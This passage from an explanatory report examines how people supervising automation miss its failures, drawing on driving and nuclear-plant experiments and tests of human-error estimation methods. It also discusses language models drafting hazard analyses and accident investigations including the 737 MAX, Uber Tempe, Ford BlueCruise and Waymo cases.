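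The car in front moved aside three seconds before impact, when drivers travelling at 70 kilometres an hour were about 58 metres from the object. An emergency stop at 7.5 metres per second squared takes about 25 metres, and a one-second reaction adds another 19. That left drivers about 14 metres, or 0.7 seconds, to realise that their car was not going to brake, although they could also steer round the object. They had also been able to see the object earlier, in a curve 14 seconds before reaching it, until the car in front hid it again.

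Judging by where they looked, these drivers checked the road as much as could reasonably be expected, so they do not fit the definition of complacency. Their behavior is closer to automation bias, although the car gave them no recommendation beyond carrying on as before. Victor and colleagues call the problem an expectation mismatch, meaning that the drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act. The hazard analysis of the control loop predicted this scenario.

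Some features of the experiment may have made crashes more likely than on a public road. The drivers were all Volvo employees and may have trusted the car more than other drivers would. The researchers had told them that the study was about their experiences of "autonomous driving", a term that does not suggest the car needs supervision. With a safety driver on board and no other traffic, they may also have assumed that nobody would let them get hurt. Some may have thought that a rubbish bag was not worth an emergency stop.

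The experiment also had no comparison group driving without automation, so the 28 per cent does not show how many would have crashed anyway. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* made that comparison in a simulator, where people met the same hazards with and without the automation. When a hazard such as a pedestrian developed into a real danger, drivers using hands-off automation braked or steered significantly later, and closer to a collision, than when they drove themselves. Most drivers acted in anticipation when driving manually.

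There was little sign that the automation delayed drivers' first look at the hazard. The one significant difference involved a pedestrian who did not step out, and the researchers thought it could be due to chance. In the simulator, as on the test track, much of the delay therefore came after drivers had looked. Where drivers look still matters, because a driver who is reading a message will not see the obstacle. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some earlier studies found drivers looked away from the road much more with the automation on, while others did not. Findings about workload are also mixed.

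### Is complacency an explanation?

Some researchers think that "complacency" adds nothing to the observation that somebody missed a failure. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that an operator can watch a system as well as possible and still miss things. If she glances at each of ten gauges once every ten seconds, she will miss about half of all warnings that last five seconds, however conscientious she is. To show that she was complacent, a researcher must work out how often she should have looked at each gauge and show that she looked less often.

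Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel went further in 2004, calling complacency a folk model, an everyday label passed off as a scientific explanation. An investigator learns that a pilot missed a failure, concludes that the pilot was complacent, and then gives complacency as the reason the pilot missed it. The only evidence for the cause is the event it is supposed to explain, so nothing could prove the investigator wrong.

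Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Wickens argued in a 2008 reply that many experiments support concepts such as trust in automation and situation awareness, and that researchers can measure these concepts separately from the outcome and use them to make predictions that could turn out to be false.

The 1993 flight simulation supports part of this reply. Everyone did the same tasks, but people whose automation varied in reliability caught more failures than people whose automation had constant reliability. The constant-reliability group could therefore have caught more, and the difference in reliability came before their misses. It is less clear whether they should have caught more, because closer monitoring might have made their tracking and fuel management worse. The critics have a stronger case about accidents, because nobody has measured how often the operator was looking beforehand or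 worked out how often would have been enough.

A risk analyst can avoid much of this dispute by using the rate at which people miss failures under stated conditions. The cause still matters when choosing a remedy, because a driver who isn't looking needs different help from one who expects the car to brake.

### What reduced the effect

Changing the automation's reliability every ten minutes helped people detect its failures in the flight simulation, but a car maker cannot deliberately make its cars fail to detect other vehicles more often. Bainbridge had already considered raising the failure rate to keep operators alert, and rejected the idea because operators would stop trusting the system.

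Training is safer when it lets people experience failures. In a 2008 experiment, J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey found that people who had met failures of a diagnostic aid during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though still not completely. The Volvo drivers in the third experiment were only told about the car's limitations in a lesson, and some of them still drove into the object. A lesson followed by a simulated failure might work better, but car buyers rarely get either.

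Training may also wear off. Bainbridge pointed out that people retrieve knowledge less efficiently when they seldom use it, and suggested letting plant operators take manual control briefly in every shift. Where this is impractical, they need regular simulator practice. They need more of it as the automation improves, because they get less practice in their ordinary work.

Attention reminders got drivers to look at the road, which should prevent crashes caused by looking elsewhere, but the reminders did not correct the belief that the car would brake. Victor and colleagues concluded that a car should either not depend on the driver at all or make it unmistakable that the driver has to stay in charge. They did not test a design that does the latter, so an analyst should not assume that a clearer display will solve the problem.

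### Using the results in a risk estimate

The Volvo result suits the driver's branch of an event tree because it counts only drivers whose car had already failed to avoid the obstacle. In the stopped-vehicle example, the system fails in 1 of 100 encounters. If 28 per cent of drivers then fail, a collision happens in about 1 in 360 encounters, compared with 1 in 10,000 when the driver's failure rate was an independent 1 per cent. A 28 per cent failure rate falls between moderate and high dependence on THERP's scale. In the fault tree, the probability that a driver looks but reacts too late was 0.002, about 1/140 of the rate on the test track.

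With only 76 drivers, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19 to 39 per cent, or one collision in about 530 to 260 encounters. Analysts should not adjust this figure again for dependence or for the difficulty of the situation, because the drivers were already facing a difficult situation in a car that had failed. The figure also applies only to similar conditions, since drivers would probably do better with ten seconds to react and worse on an unlit road.

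The experiments are also far too short to reproduce normal use. The Volvo drivers met the obstacle after about 22 miles. In the earlier example, a car met a stopped vehicle once every 1,000 miles and failed to brake for 1 in 100 of them, so someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would wait ten years on average for the first failure. By then she may be even more certain that the car will brake, but she may also have learned its weaknesses from smaller mistakes, such as late braking in heavy traffic. A half-hour experiment cannot show which of these has the larger effect.

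The first serious failure matters most for the estimate, because few drivers will experience several. In an experiment with repeated failures, participants learn to expect them and may respond better each time. If the analyst averages their results across failures, the estimate will be too optimistic for a driver who has never seen the system fail. Each participant can experience a first failure only once, so collecting enough data is expensive.

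Small improvements are particularly hard to detect. Suppose a new dashboard display reduces the crash rate on the test track from 28 to 20 per cent. A researcher would need about 440 drivers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The two groups together would be more than ten times the size of the 76-driver sample at Volvo. A car maker that tests a few dozen drivers after each update will therefore miss most changes of this size, whether they raise or lower the crash rate.

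Without suitable experiments, an analyst is likely to choose too low a figure for human error. Feary and Roth, in *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems*, warn that estimates of human error often suffer from optimism bias, which is very hard to control without representative data from actual operations. For a car, these data would include how often drivers have to brake because the system has not, and how long they wait before braking.

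## Tests of the assessment methods themselves

Researchers have tested whether assessment methods are accurate and whether different analysts get consistent results with them. Most of these tests took place in the nuclear industry, and most examined methods that estimate human error.

### Fifteen teams and one power plant

In the 1980s the European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra, in Italy, gave several teams the same real plant to analyse and compared their answers. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) summarises four such exercises, on system reliability, common cause failures, human error and accident sequences. In the exercise on common cause failures, ten teams studied the auxiliary feedwater system of the Grohnde reactor in Germany (*European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis*, 1987).

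Fifteen teams from eleven countries took part in the human error exercise (Poucet, 1988, *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability*). *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008) reports that the teams first analysed a routine test of a German reactor's feedwater system, each in its own way. They divided the work into such different steps that the organisers could hardly compare the results.

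The organisers then named two errors, failing to notice a faulty check valve and leaving vent valves open after the test. The estimates still varied widely. In the last round, every team received one precisely defined error, already modelled, and only had to estimate its probability. This narrowed the spread, but considerable differences remained. Teams using THERP, the handbook method, had used different tables, or different entries in the same table.

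Even with the modelling differences removed, many of the estimates differed by several orders of magnitude. In the stopped-vehicle example, the results for zero and complete dependence differ by two orders of magnitude, so disagreement as large as that between the estimates could outweigh everything else in the calculation.

The teams that broke the task into the smallest steps tended to overlook the most important errors. THERP's results agreed well with those of the success likelihood index, a method in which experts rate the conditions that affect performance. But some teams had used THERP's figures to calibrate the index, which partly accounts for the agreement.

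The exercise compared single figures without their uncertainty ranges, which may have made some disagreements look larger than they were. It also did not compare the estimates with how real operators performed, so nobody could tell which team was closest.

Analysts also disagree about risks other than human error. Eleven European teams assessed the same ammonia storage plant and reached very different results, partly because failure frequencies calculated from fault trees differed considerably from those in historical records. When seven teams later repeated the exercise at another ammonia plant, they chose and ranked scenarios differently but agreed on the most important dangers. Analysts may therefore be better at identifying the main dangers than at estimating how often they will occur.

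### Estimates against known error rates

In the 1990s the psychologist Barry Kirwan tested the accuracy of THERP, HEART and JHEDI, three methods then common in the British nuclear industry. He asked 30 analysts, ten per method, to estimate the error rates for 30 tasks. He already knew the true rates, nearly all from plant records or simulators. Boring and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the estimates fell within a factor of ten of the true rate, and that about 23 of the 30 analysts produced estimates that correlated significantly with the true rates.

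That is better than the Ispra results would suggest, but a factor of ten is a generous standard. An estimate of 1 in 100 would pass if the true rate were anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. The analysts were also poor judges of their own accuracy. Kirwan left out tasks that required operators to diagnose an unfamiliar problem, which a supervisor has to do when automation fails.

An experiment by Bernhard Zimolong used a task closer to supervision. Forty-eight people looked after simulated machines and had to stop each one for maintenance before its tools wore out. They failed 2.9 per cent of the time. The estimate from the success likelihood index was 3.7 per cent, and the estimate from THERP was 1.6 or 2.4 per cent, depending on an adjustment. But when judges ranked the 12 versions of the task by difficulty, their ranking correlated only weakly with the actual one (0.38). They expected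 a second task to matter most, but motivation and the amount of information to process mattered more.

The judges had no expertise in the methods, so trained analysts might have ranked the versions better. The result still points to a risk in estimating how often a person and a machine fail together. That estimate depends on whether the person tends to fail in the same situations as the machine, and an analyst can get the person's average error rate right but be wrong about which situations the person finds hard.

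### Licensed crews with faulty gauges

The largest comparison with real operators took place at a research simulator in Halden, Norway. The NRC's *International HRA Empirical Study*, published in 2014, describes how 13 teams used 13 methods, including THERP, HEART, SPAR-H and ATHEANA, to predict how 14 licensed crews would cope with simulated accidents. The crews did not know in advance which accidents they would face, and the staff who analysed their performance had not seen the predictions.

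Each accident had a basic version and a harder one. In one accident, a tube leaked in a steam generator, a heat exchanger that carries heat away from the reactor, and the crew had to find and isolate the leaking generator. In the other, the steam generators lost their water supply. Before they ran dry, the crew had to start "bleed and feed", which cools the reactor by releasing hot water through relief valves and pumping in cold water.

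| Task | Complication | Crews that failed to do it in time |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the leaking steam generator | None | 1 of 14 |
| Isolate the leaking steam generator | Broken steam line and no radiation readings | 7 of 14 |
| Start bleed and feed | None | 0 of 10 |
| Start bleed and feed | Two of three level gauges reading too high | 7 of 10 |

The test in the last row comes closest to a failure of a machine and its supervisor together, because the gauges were faulty. The crews were supposed to start bleed and feed when the water in two steam generators fell below 12 per cent, but two gauges stayed above that level however little water was left. Only one crew recognised the fault and acted on it in time. Two others started in time because their own earlier actions had raised the reactor's pressure. Much like the Volvo drivers who looked at the obstacle and hit it, two of the late crews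 had the water levels plotted over time in front of them and still did not realise that the gauges were wrong.

These results give the chance that people fail once the equipment has misled them, which is the figure needed for an event tree. The failure rate was 70 per cent here, and no crew failed when the gauges worked. With ten crews, the true rate could be anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent. The crews were also one person short and practised this accident only every six years.

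The predictions varied greatly between methods, for both easy and hard tasks. On the hardest tasks, some were far too optimistic. Several teams correctly identified what would make a task difficult but did not raise its error probability to match. Others assigned error probabilities less than a factor of ten apart to tasks of very different difficulty. No method was consistently cautious, so the NRC warned against assuming that any of them gives a safe upper limit.

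The study also tested how the methods treat dependence. Most teams applied THERP's formulas to crews that had started bleed and feed too late, and predicted that these crews would probably do worse on the next task, which was to start it before the core was damaged. All seven crews succeeded, the slowest 24 minutes after the steam generators ran dry. If the formula for high dependence were right, each crew would have had at least an even chance of failing, and the chance of all seven succeeding would have been at most 1 in 128.

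New information explains much of this. Once the steam generators were empty, their gauges showed flat lines at different levels, which made the fault easier to spot. The NRC concluded that analysts should focus more on what a crew learns between two tasks and less on fixed features such as whether the same people do both. A driver who has missed a stopped vehicle also gets new information, but has perhaps two seconds to use it.

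With one exception, only one team used each method at Halden, so a bad prediction could have come from the method or the team. A follow-up, the US HRA Empirical Study, separated the two by giving each of four methods to two or three teams, nine in all. The teams predicted how four crews would perform in an American plant's training simulator. Teams using the same method still produced noticeably different probabilities, largely because they had understood the operators' task differently before they began to calculate, which better formulas would not correct.

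### STPA against fault trees and FMEA

STPA, the control-based hazard analysis, gives no probabilities to check, so researchers have compared it with older methods by what each finds. Leveson and Thomas write in the *STPA Handbook* that in such comparisons STPA found every scenario the older methods did and many more, in less time. Both have a stake in the result, since Leveson created the method and Thomas helped develop it.

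In 2015, Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner ran a controlled experiment in which 21 students applied fault trees, FMEA and STPA to software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision avoidance. The students identified a wider range of software safety requirements with STPA but needed more time, contrary to the handbook's claim. They found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner were developing tools for STPA at the time. Students learning three new methods may also not work as experienced engineers do.

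In 2019 Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA with FMEA on a car's forward collision avoidance system, which does much the same job as the braking software in the stopped-vehicle example. The two methods gave broadly similar results. This is evidence against the claim that STPA always finds many more hazards, but it is a single case study, and STPA may still have an advantage on systems with more software or more people.

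Counting hazards is also a weak test. An analyst can lengthen a list by splitting one hazard into three, and a long list may still omit the one that later causes a death. A better test would give analysts the original design of a system that has since had an accident, without telling them about the accident, and see who finds the cause. The *STPA Handbook* says that some comparisons did this and that only STPA found the cause. Researchers with no stake in the method would need to repeat the result before a regulator could rely on it.

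### Language models as hazard analysts

Engineers now use language models to draft fault trees, FMEA tables and lists of unsafe control actions. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, notes that some vendors promise to cut the work of safety certification by 60 to 80 per cent, and collects several measurements of quality:

- Simeon Diemert and Jens Weber (2023) found that 64 per cent of a model's responses in a hazard analysis contained something useful.
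- Charalampidou and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT-4 write unsafe control actions for STPA, and experts had to correct about half.
- Qi and colleagues (2025) had four leading models carry out hazard and operability studies on their own. Only 19 to 37 per cent of the scenarios made sense.
- Collier and colleagues (2025) found that models were adequate at thinking up hazards but struggled to put numbers on the risks.

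A 2026 benchmark, *From hallucinations to hazards*, also found that quality varied a great deal from one category of hazard to another.

Models have improved quickly, so the error rates for ChatGPT-4 probably overstate how often a current model gets an entry wrong. A larger problem is that the studies mostly counted how much of the output was usable. For safety, the number of real hazards the model left out matters more, because a list can omit half of them even if every entry is correct.

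### The competence shadow

In Siddique's argument, the "competence shadow" is the set of hazards that an engineer reviewing the model's list never considers because the list has already shaped her thinking. Siddique proposes four causes: the list suggests what kinds of hazard to look for, checking it takes time away from searching, an engineer who finds something the AI missed doubts herself, and managers shorten the schedule because the first draft took only minutes.

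The theory turns these into a formula. If the AI finds a share *a* of the hazards, the engineer would find a share *h* unaided, and she keeps a fraction *r* of that ability when she starts from the AI's list, then:

share found = a + (1 − a) × r × h

Siddique sets *a* at 0.65 and *h* at 0.85, and multiplies four assumed effects to get *r*: 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.1. Out of 100 hazards, the AI misses 35. The engineer would have found about 30 of those alone but now finds only three, so the two together find 68 where she would have found 85. Siddique compares this with other ways of working:

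| Way of working | Share of hazards found |
|---|---|
| One engineer without AI | 85% |
| AI writes the list, one engineer reviews it | 68% |
| Three engineers and the AI work separately, then combine their lists | 88% |
| Engineer does the analysis, AI does the formatting and cross-references | 84% |
| Engineer goes first, AI looks for gaps | 90% |

These percentages are calculated from inputs that Siddique calls illustrative and says nobody has measured in safety engineering. Siddique also says that the conclusions hold for a wide range of values, but some are less robust than that. The 90 per cent assumes that managers cut the engineer's time only when the AI goes first. If they cut it by 40 per cent in both cases, letting the engineer go first finds 67 per cent of the hazards, slightly less than the 68 per cent for reviewing the AI's list. The 88 per cent comes almost entirely from the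 two extra engineers, since removing the AI from that formula lowers the result by less than 0.2 percentage points. Siddique also makes an arithmetical error in saying that reviewing is harmless once the AI finds 74 per cent of hazards, since the paper's own formula gives 84 per cent.

The fraction *r* is the most useful part of the theory because researchers could measure it. With Siddique's other figures unchanged, reviewing the AI's list does harm only if *r* is below 0.67, meaning that the engineer keeps less than 67 per cent of her unaided ability to find what the AI missed. The mammography studies offer a rough comparison. Of the cancers the detection tool left unmarked, readers caught 33 per cent with the tool and 54 per cent without it, so *r* was about 0.61. When the tool marked only the wrong places, *r* was about 0.82. These values fall on either side of the break-even point, and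 both are far above Siddique's 0.1.

The X-ray studies involved a different task from hazard analysis, and their readers were not assigned to groups at random. Siddique's best evidence from office work is a field experiment with 758 consultants by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which AI help lowered performance by 19 percentage points on a task beyond the AI's ability. This result supports the general worry about relying on AI, but it does not show that engineers overlook hazards for the four reasons Siddique gives, or how large the effect is. A trial could settle this by giving some engineers an AI-written list with known omissions and others no list, then counting how many of the omitted hazards each group finds. Until someone runs such a trial, having engineers write their own lists before they see the AI's is a simple precaution, provided they get the time.

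### Predicting joint failure

No published test has required analysts to predict how often a learned model and the person supervising it will fail together. The Halden crews faced faulty gauges, but the experimenters chose the fault and made sure it occurred, so the study could not show how often equipment and crew would fail at once in service. The crews also had not spent months watching a machine that was nearly always right. The comparisons of STPA with other methods did not measure how often any of the hazards led to an accident. In 2025, Xiao and colleagues listed scarce data and reliance on expert judgement among the field's persistent problems.

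The Halden design would suit a test with a car. Analysts would receive a description of the car, its displays and its drivers, and predict what share of drivers would hit a stopped vehicle that the system had missed. They would make separate predictions for new drivers and for owners with six months' experience, and for two versions of the software, one of which fails ten times as often as the other. Researchers would then invite both kinds of driver to a test track, as Volvo did.

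Such a test need not be very large. With 76 drivers, the number in the Volvo experiments whose car did not avoid the object, THERP's formulas predict about 1 collision at zero dependence, 5 at low, 11 at moderate and 38 at high. A trial of that size could not distinguish neighbouring levels with certainty at the low end, but it would show whether an analyst had assumed independence when the true dependence was moderate. Finding owners who have used each version for six months would be harder, because car makers often update the software of a whole fleet at once.

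## What accident investigations found

Investigators have reconstructed several cases in which a machine and its supervisor both failed, although analysts' predictions of joint failure remain untested. Many of these reconstructions come from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes and recommends changes but cannot order them. Its reports often describe the engineers' assumptions, so readers can compare what the engineers expected the operator to do with what happened.

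### Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air flight crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. Together the crashes killed 346 people. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s, and in both, a false sensor reading caused software to push the nose down repeatedly.

Boeing added the software, called MCAS, because the MAX's larger engines tended to lift the nose when the aircraft was already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. MCAS countered this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle, but MCAS used only one. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading was still high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

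Boeing classed the hazard of MCAS activating when it should not as "major", the second lowest of four categories, according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The label meant that the hazard would be rare and might reduce the crew's control of the aircraft or increase their workload. The Indonesian investigators' *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (KNKT, 2019) explains that only the two higher categories require a fault tree or a failure mode and effects analysis, so Boeing did not draw a fault tree for unintended MCAS activation.

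The classification depended on how pilots would respond. Following guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser and immediately counter it. It also assumed that, if the movement continued, they would follow a memorised procedure that includes switching off the stabiliser's electric motor. AirlineRatings reports that the guidance allowed pilots three seconds to respond.

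Boeing checked these assumptions with pilots in a simulator, but it moved the stabiliser directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor. On a real flight, a faulty sensor also sets off a stall warning that shakes the control column, and alerts that the captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagree with the first officer's. The pilots in the simulator had none of these warnings. KNKT adds that the tests covered movements of up to 0.6 degrees, although the final design allowed 2.5 degrees at low speed, and that Boeing did not consider repeated activations. The NTSB gives a slightly different account, in which pilots reassessed the hazard in the simulator after the design change and left its classification unchanged.

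Three crews are known to have faced the fault. The first flew the Lion Air aircraft from Bali to Jakarta the night before it crashed. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit warned the captain that the aircraft was diving. After the stabiliser had moved automatically several times, the captain switched off its motor and adjusted it by hand for the rest of the flight. The next crew countered more than 20 automatic movements over six minutes without switching off the motor, but did not fully counter the last few.

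The Ethiopian crew did switch off the stabiliser motor, as the FAA had directed after the first crash. But the stabiliser was still tilted, so they had to keep pulling on the controls to hold the nose up. Flight data suggest they turned the motor back on about half a minute before impact, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

These pilots were dealing with several warnings at once and were not complacent. The sensor that gave MCAS false data also set off the warnings that made MCAS's error hard to diagnose. This was a common cause failure that affected both the automation and the pilots. An estimate of how often pilots mishandle a runaway stabiliser would have been too low, because it would be based on pilots who faced no other warnings.

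On the usual aviation scale, a major failure may occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one less than once in a billion. If MCAS had activated wrongly as often as a major failure may occur, the assumption about pilots would have required crews to keep control in all but fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, so that crashes stayed within the catastrophic limit. Two of the three known crews lost control. With only three flights, the true rate could be as low as about 9 per cent, but that is still more than 900 times the 1 in 10,000 allowed.

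After the first crash, and three months before the second, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software, according to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee. The estimate assumed that about 1 crew in 100 would fail to cope with the fault.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect pilots' responses. It recommended that the FAA develop tested methods for checking assumptions about pilots and require manufacturers to assess the effect of every alert that could accompany a failure. A 2002 study by the FAA and industry had pointed out that no method was available for estimating the probability of human error with a particular aircraft design. By then the nuclear industry had been using human reliability analysis for two decades. Its methods might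 not have helped much, though, because many of the teams that used them at Halden badly underestimated how often faulty gauges would mislead a crew.

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and to activate only once each time the angle became too steep. A law passed the following month set a deadline for new airliner designs to include an alerting system that helps crews decide what to do first. Congress later exempted the last two MAX models, but required Boeing to give MAX pilots a way to silence a false stall warning.

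The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) standardised the criteria manufacturers use to assess flight controls and other systems. The 2022 proposal for this rule defined a "single failure" to include any set of occurrences that cannot be shown to be independent. This treats common causes sensibly, but the definitions do not count errors as failures, so the test does not cover a pilot confused by the warnings. The ban on single failures also applies only to hazards classed as catastrophic, and Boeing's assumption about pilots had kept MCAS out of that class.

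### Uber in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a dark road, away from any crossing. An operator sat at the wheel to take over if the software made a mistake.

Uber relied heavily on this operator. The car, a Volvo, came with automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Uber's software also delayed braking for one second after it detected an emergency, so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently. During that second, the software checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to act. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

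The NTSB's final report, published in November 2019, reconstructs the last few seconds:

| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's path, and planned to steer round her |
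| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle directly ahead, recognised an emergency and began the one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where the pedestrian had been, so it could not work out that she was moving steadily towards the car's lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

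The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone and spent about a third of the trip looking down. She looked up about one second before impact, took hold of the steering wheel just before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and braked afterwards.

If the car had braked at 7 metres per second squared as soon as it recognised the emergency, without the one-second delay, it would still have hit her at just under 20 mph. She might have survived that, but the car would have had to recognise the danger earlier to stop in time. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own emergency braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three.

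The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators, and its lack of measures against their complacency. Uber's managers rarely reviewed the recordings from the camera facing the operator.

The software and the operator were each a weaker safeguard because of the other. Uber limited the car's braking because an operator was there to intervene, and the operator was free to watch her phone because the car was driving. An analyst who treated the two as independent, and multiplied a failure rate for ordinary emergency braking by one for ordinary drivers, would have missed both effects.

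### Ford BlueCruise

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in early 2024 that closely match the example of a car that comes upon a stopped vehicle. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling on a motorway at night using BlueCruise, Ford's partial driving automation, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved roads. Neither the car nor the driver braked or steered away in either crash.

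| | San Antonio, 24 February | Philadelphia, 3 March |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | 9:48 p.m., lit road, light traffic | 3:16 a.m., roadworks |
| Speed and limit | 75 mph in a 70 mph zone | 72 mph in a 45 mph zone |
| Time for which a driver could have seen the stopped car | About 12 seconds | 5 seconds at most |
| What the car recorded | No request for emergency braking | Stopped car detected 0.4 seconds before impact, with too little confidence to brake |
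| Where the driver was looking | Mostly at the navigation screen | Towards the windscreen, probably at a phone |
| Deaths | 1 | 2 |

Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph. "Stationary" here means the sensors have never detected the object moving. At high speed the car has to identify objects from further away, and Ford was concerned that it would mistake signs and bridges for vehicles and brake suddenly in traffic. The owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph limit.

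Automatic emergency braking had no such cut-off, but it needed high-confidence detection from the camera and radar together. Ford told investigators that it would not expect this generation of the technology to react to a stationary vehicle when the car was travelling at high speed in the dark. BlueCruise nevertheless allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph, day or night. Ford could therefore rely only on the driver to avoid a stationary vehicle at high speed in the dark.

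Ford relied on a camera to keep drivers attentive. The system issued an alert when a driver looked away from the road for five seconds, but a glance back of only 0.2 seconds restarted the timer. In principle, a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.9 seconds and glance back for 0.2 without ever triggering an alert, leaving her eyes off the road 96 per cent of the time. At 75 mph, the car would travel about 165 metres each time she looked away.

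The driver in the San Antonio crash was following directions to a charging station. The camera system alerted him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds he looked at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, and the system recorded him as attentive. The NTSB calculates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

Euro NCAP, a European car-testing programme, gives credit for systems that warn drivers who look away from the road for a total of 10 seconds within a 30-second period, and that restart the count only after the driver looks at the road for two seconds. Such a system would probably have warned this driver again, but it might not have prevented the crash, since he had already received two alerts and gone back to the screen.

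In Philadelphia, the camera recorded the driver as looking ahead for the last five seconds before impact. An image from two seconds before impact shows her holding what appears to be a phone near the top of the steering wheel. When investigators seated someone in the same position in a similar car and asked him to look at a phone there, the system consistently recorded him as looking at the road.

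### Why both safeguards failed in the same situation

The car and the driver both had trouble with stationary vehicles on fast roads at night. Radar has difficulty distinguishing a vehicle that has been still since it came into range from a sign or a bridge, and darkness makes it harder to identify the object by camera. Drivers also struggle to judge from a distance whether a pair of tail lights is moving, and they don't expect a vehicle to be stopped in the lane when traffic is light. In the formula for joint failure, the covariance is positive because both failure probabilities are high in the same situation.

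Drivers also have little reason to suspect that the car handles this situation poorly. Partial automation works most smoothly on straight, quiet motorways, and the NTSB notes that drivers may learn from experience that they do not need to intervene there. They can use the system for months without meeting a stationary vehicle. When the car follows other traffic, it brakes for every vehicle that slows down, so drivers get good evidence of how it responds to moving vehicles but don't learn how it responds to stationary ones.

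The earlier fault tree would badly understate this risk. It assumes a 1 in 100 chance that the system fails to brake. That could be a reasonable average over all encounters, but it is far too low for this one, where Ford did not expect the car to react. If the car is certain not to brake, the chance of a collision equals the chance that the driver does not act in time. An analyst who had read Ford's design documents could have worked this out without crash data.

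The driver can also make the system more likely to fail. In Philadelphia, the driver was travelling 27 mph over the 45 mph limit. At the limit, the cut-off for stationary vehicles would not have applied, and the NTSB concluded that the car would have been more likely to warn her sooner or reduce the force of the crash. Ford let drivers use BlueCruise without the feature that adjusts the car's speed to the limit, and drivers who used that feature could still set it to 20 mph over.

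The NTSB named overreliance on the automation in both probable causes. The evidence is stronger for the San Antonio crash. The driver was apparently sober, had driven the car more than 11,000 miles and understood the system. Investigators also had a record of where he was looking, so they did not have to infer inattention from the crash. But some drivers look at a screen for too long in any car, and investigators had no record of how he used the navigation screen when driving without automation. They also did not interview him.

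In Philadelphia, the driver's estimated blood alcohol was about twice the legal limit. Alcohol alone could explain why she did not react, and investigators could not separate its effect from the effects of the automation or the phone.

### Waymo in Austin

A person can also turn a machine's correct action into an error. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a driverless Waymo car that met a school bus picking up children in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop.

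The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the assistant replied. Nobody was hurt.

The software's ability to reject advice helps protect against instructions it can recognise as dangerous, such as driving into a wall. It helps much less when the car requests help with something it cannot determine itself. Here the question was whether the signals were active, so the software had little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

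Unlike the car in the stopped-vehicle example, the one in Austin was already in a safe state until the assistant's mistake led it to leave. An event tree that included the assistant only as someone who might prevent an accident would omit this sequence. An event tree also needs an error rate specific to the questions cars send to assistants, which are likely to be harder than average because the software handles the easy cases itself.

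The NTSB has not determined why the assistant answered wrongly. Possible explanations include a poor video image, time pressure, and the sight of other traffic driving past the bus. The software's part was already known, because Waymo had told the US road safety regulator in December 2025 that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles for a software update, after earlier incidents with school buses.

### A Tesla in Katy, Texas

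On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house at more than 70 mph, killing a woman inside. The driver told police that the car's self-driving software was on, according to Newsday's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame* (2026). Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software only partially automates driving, so the driver was responsible for supervising it.

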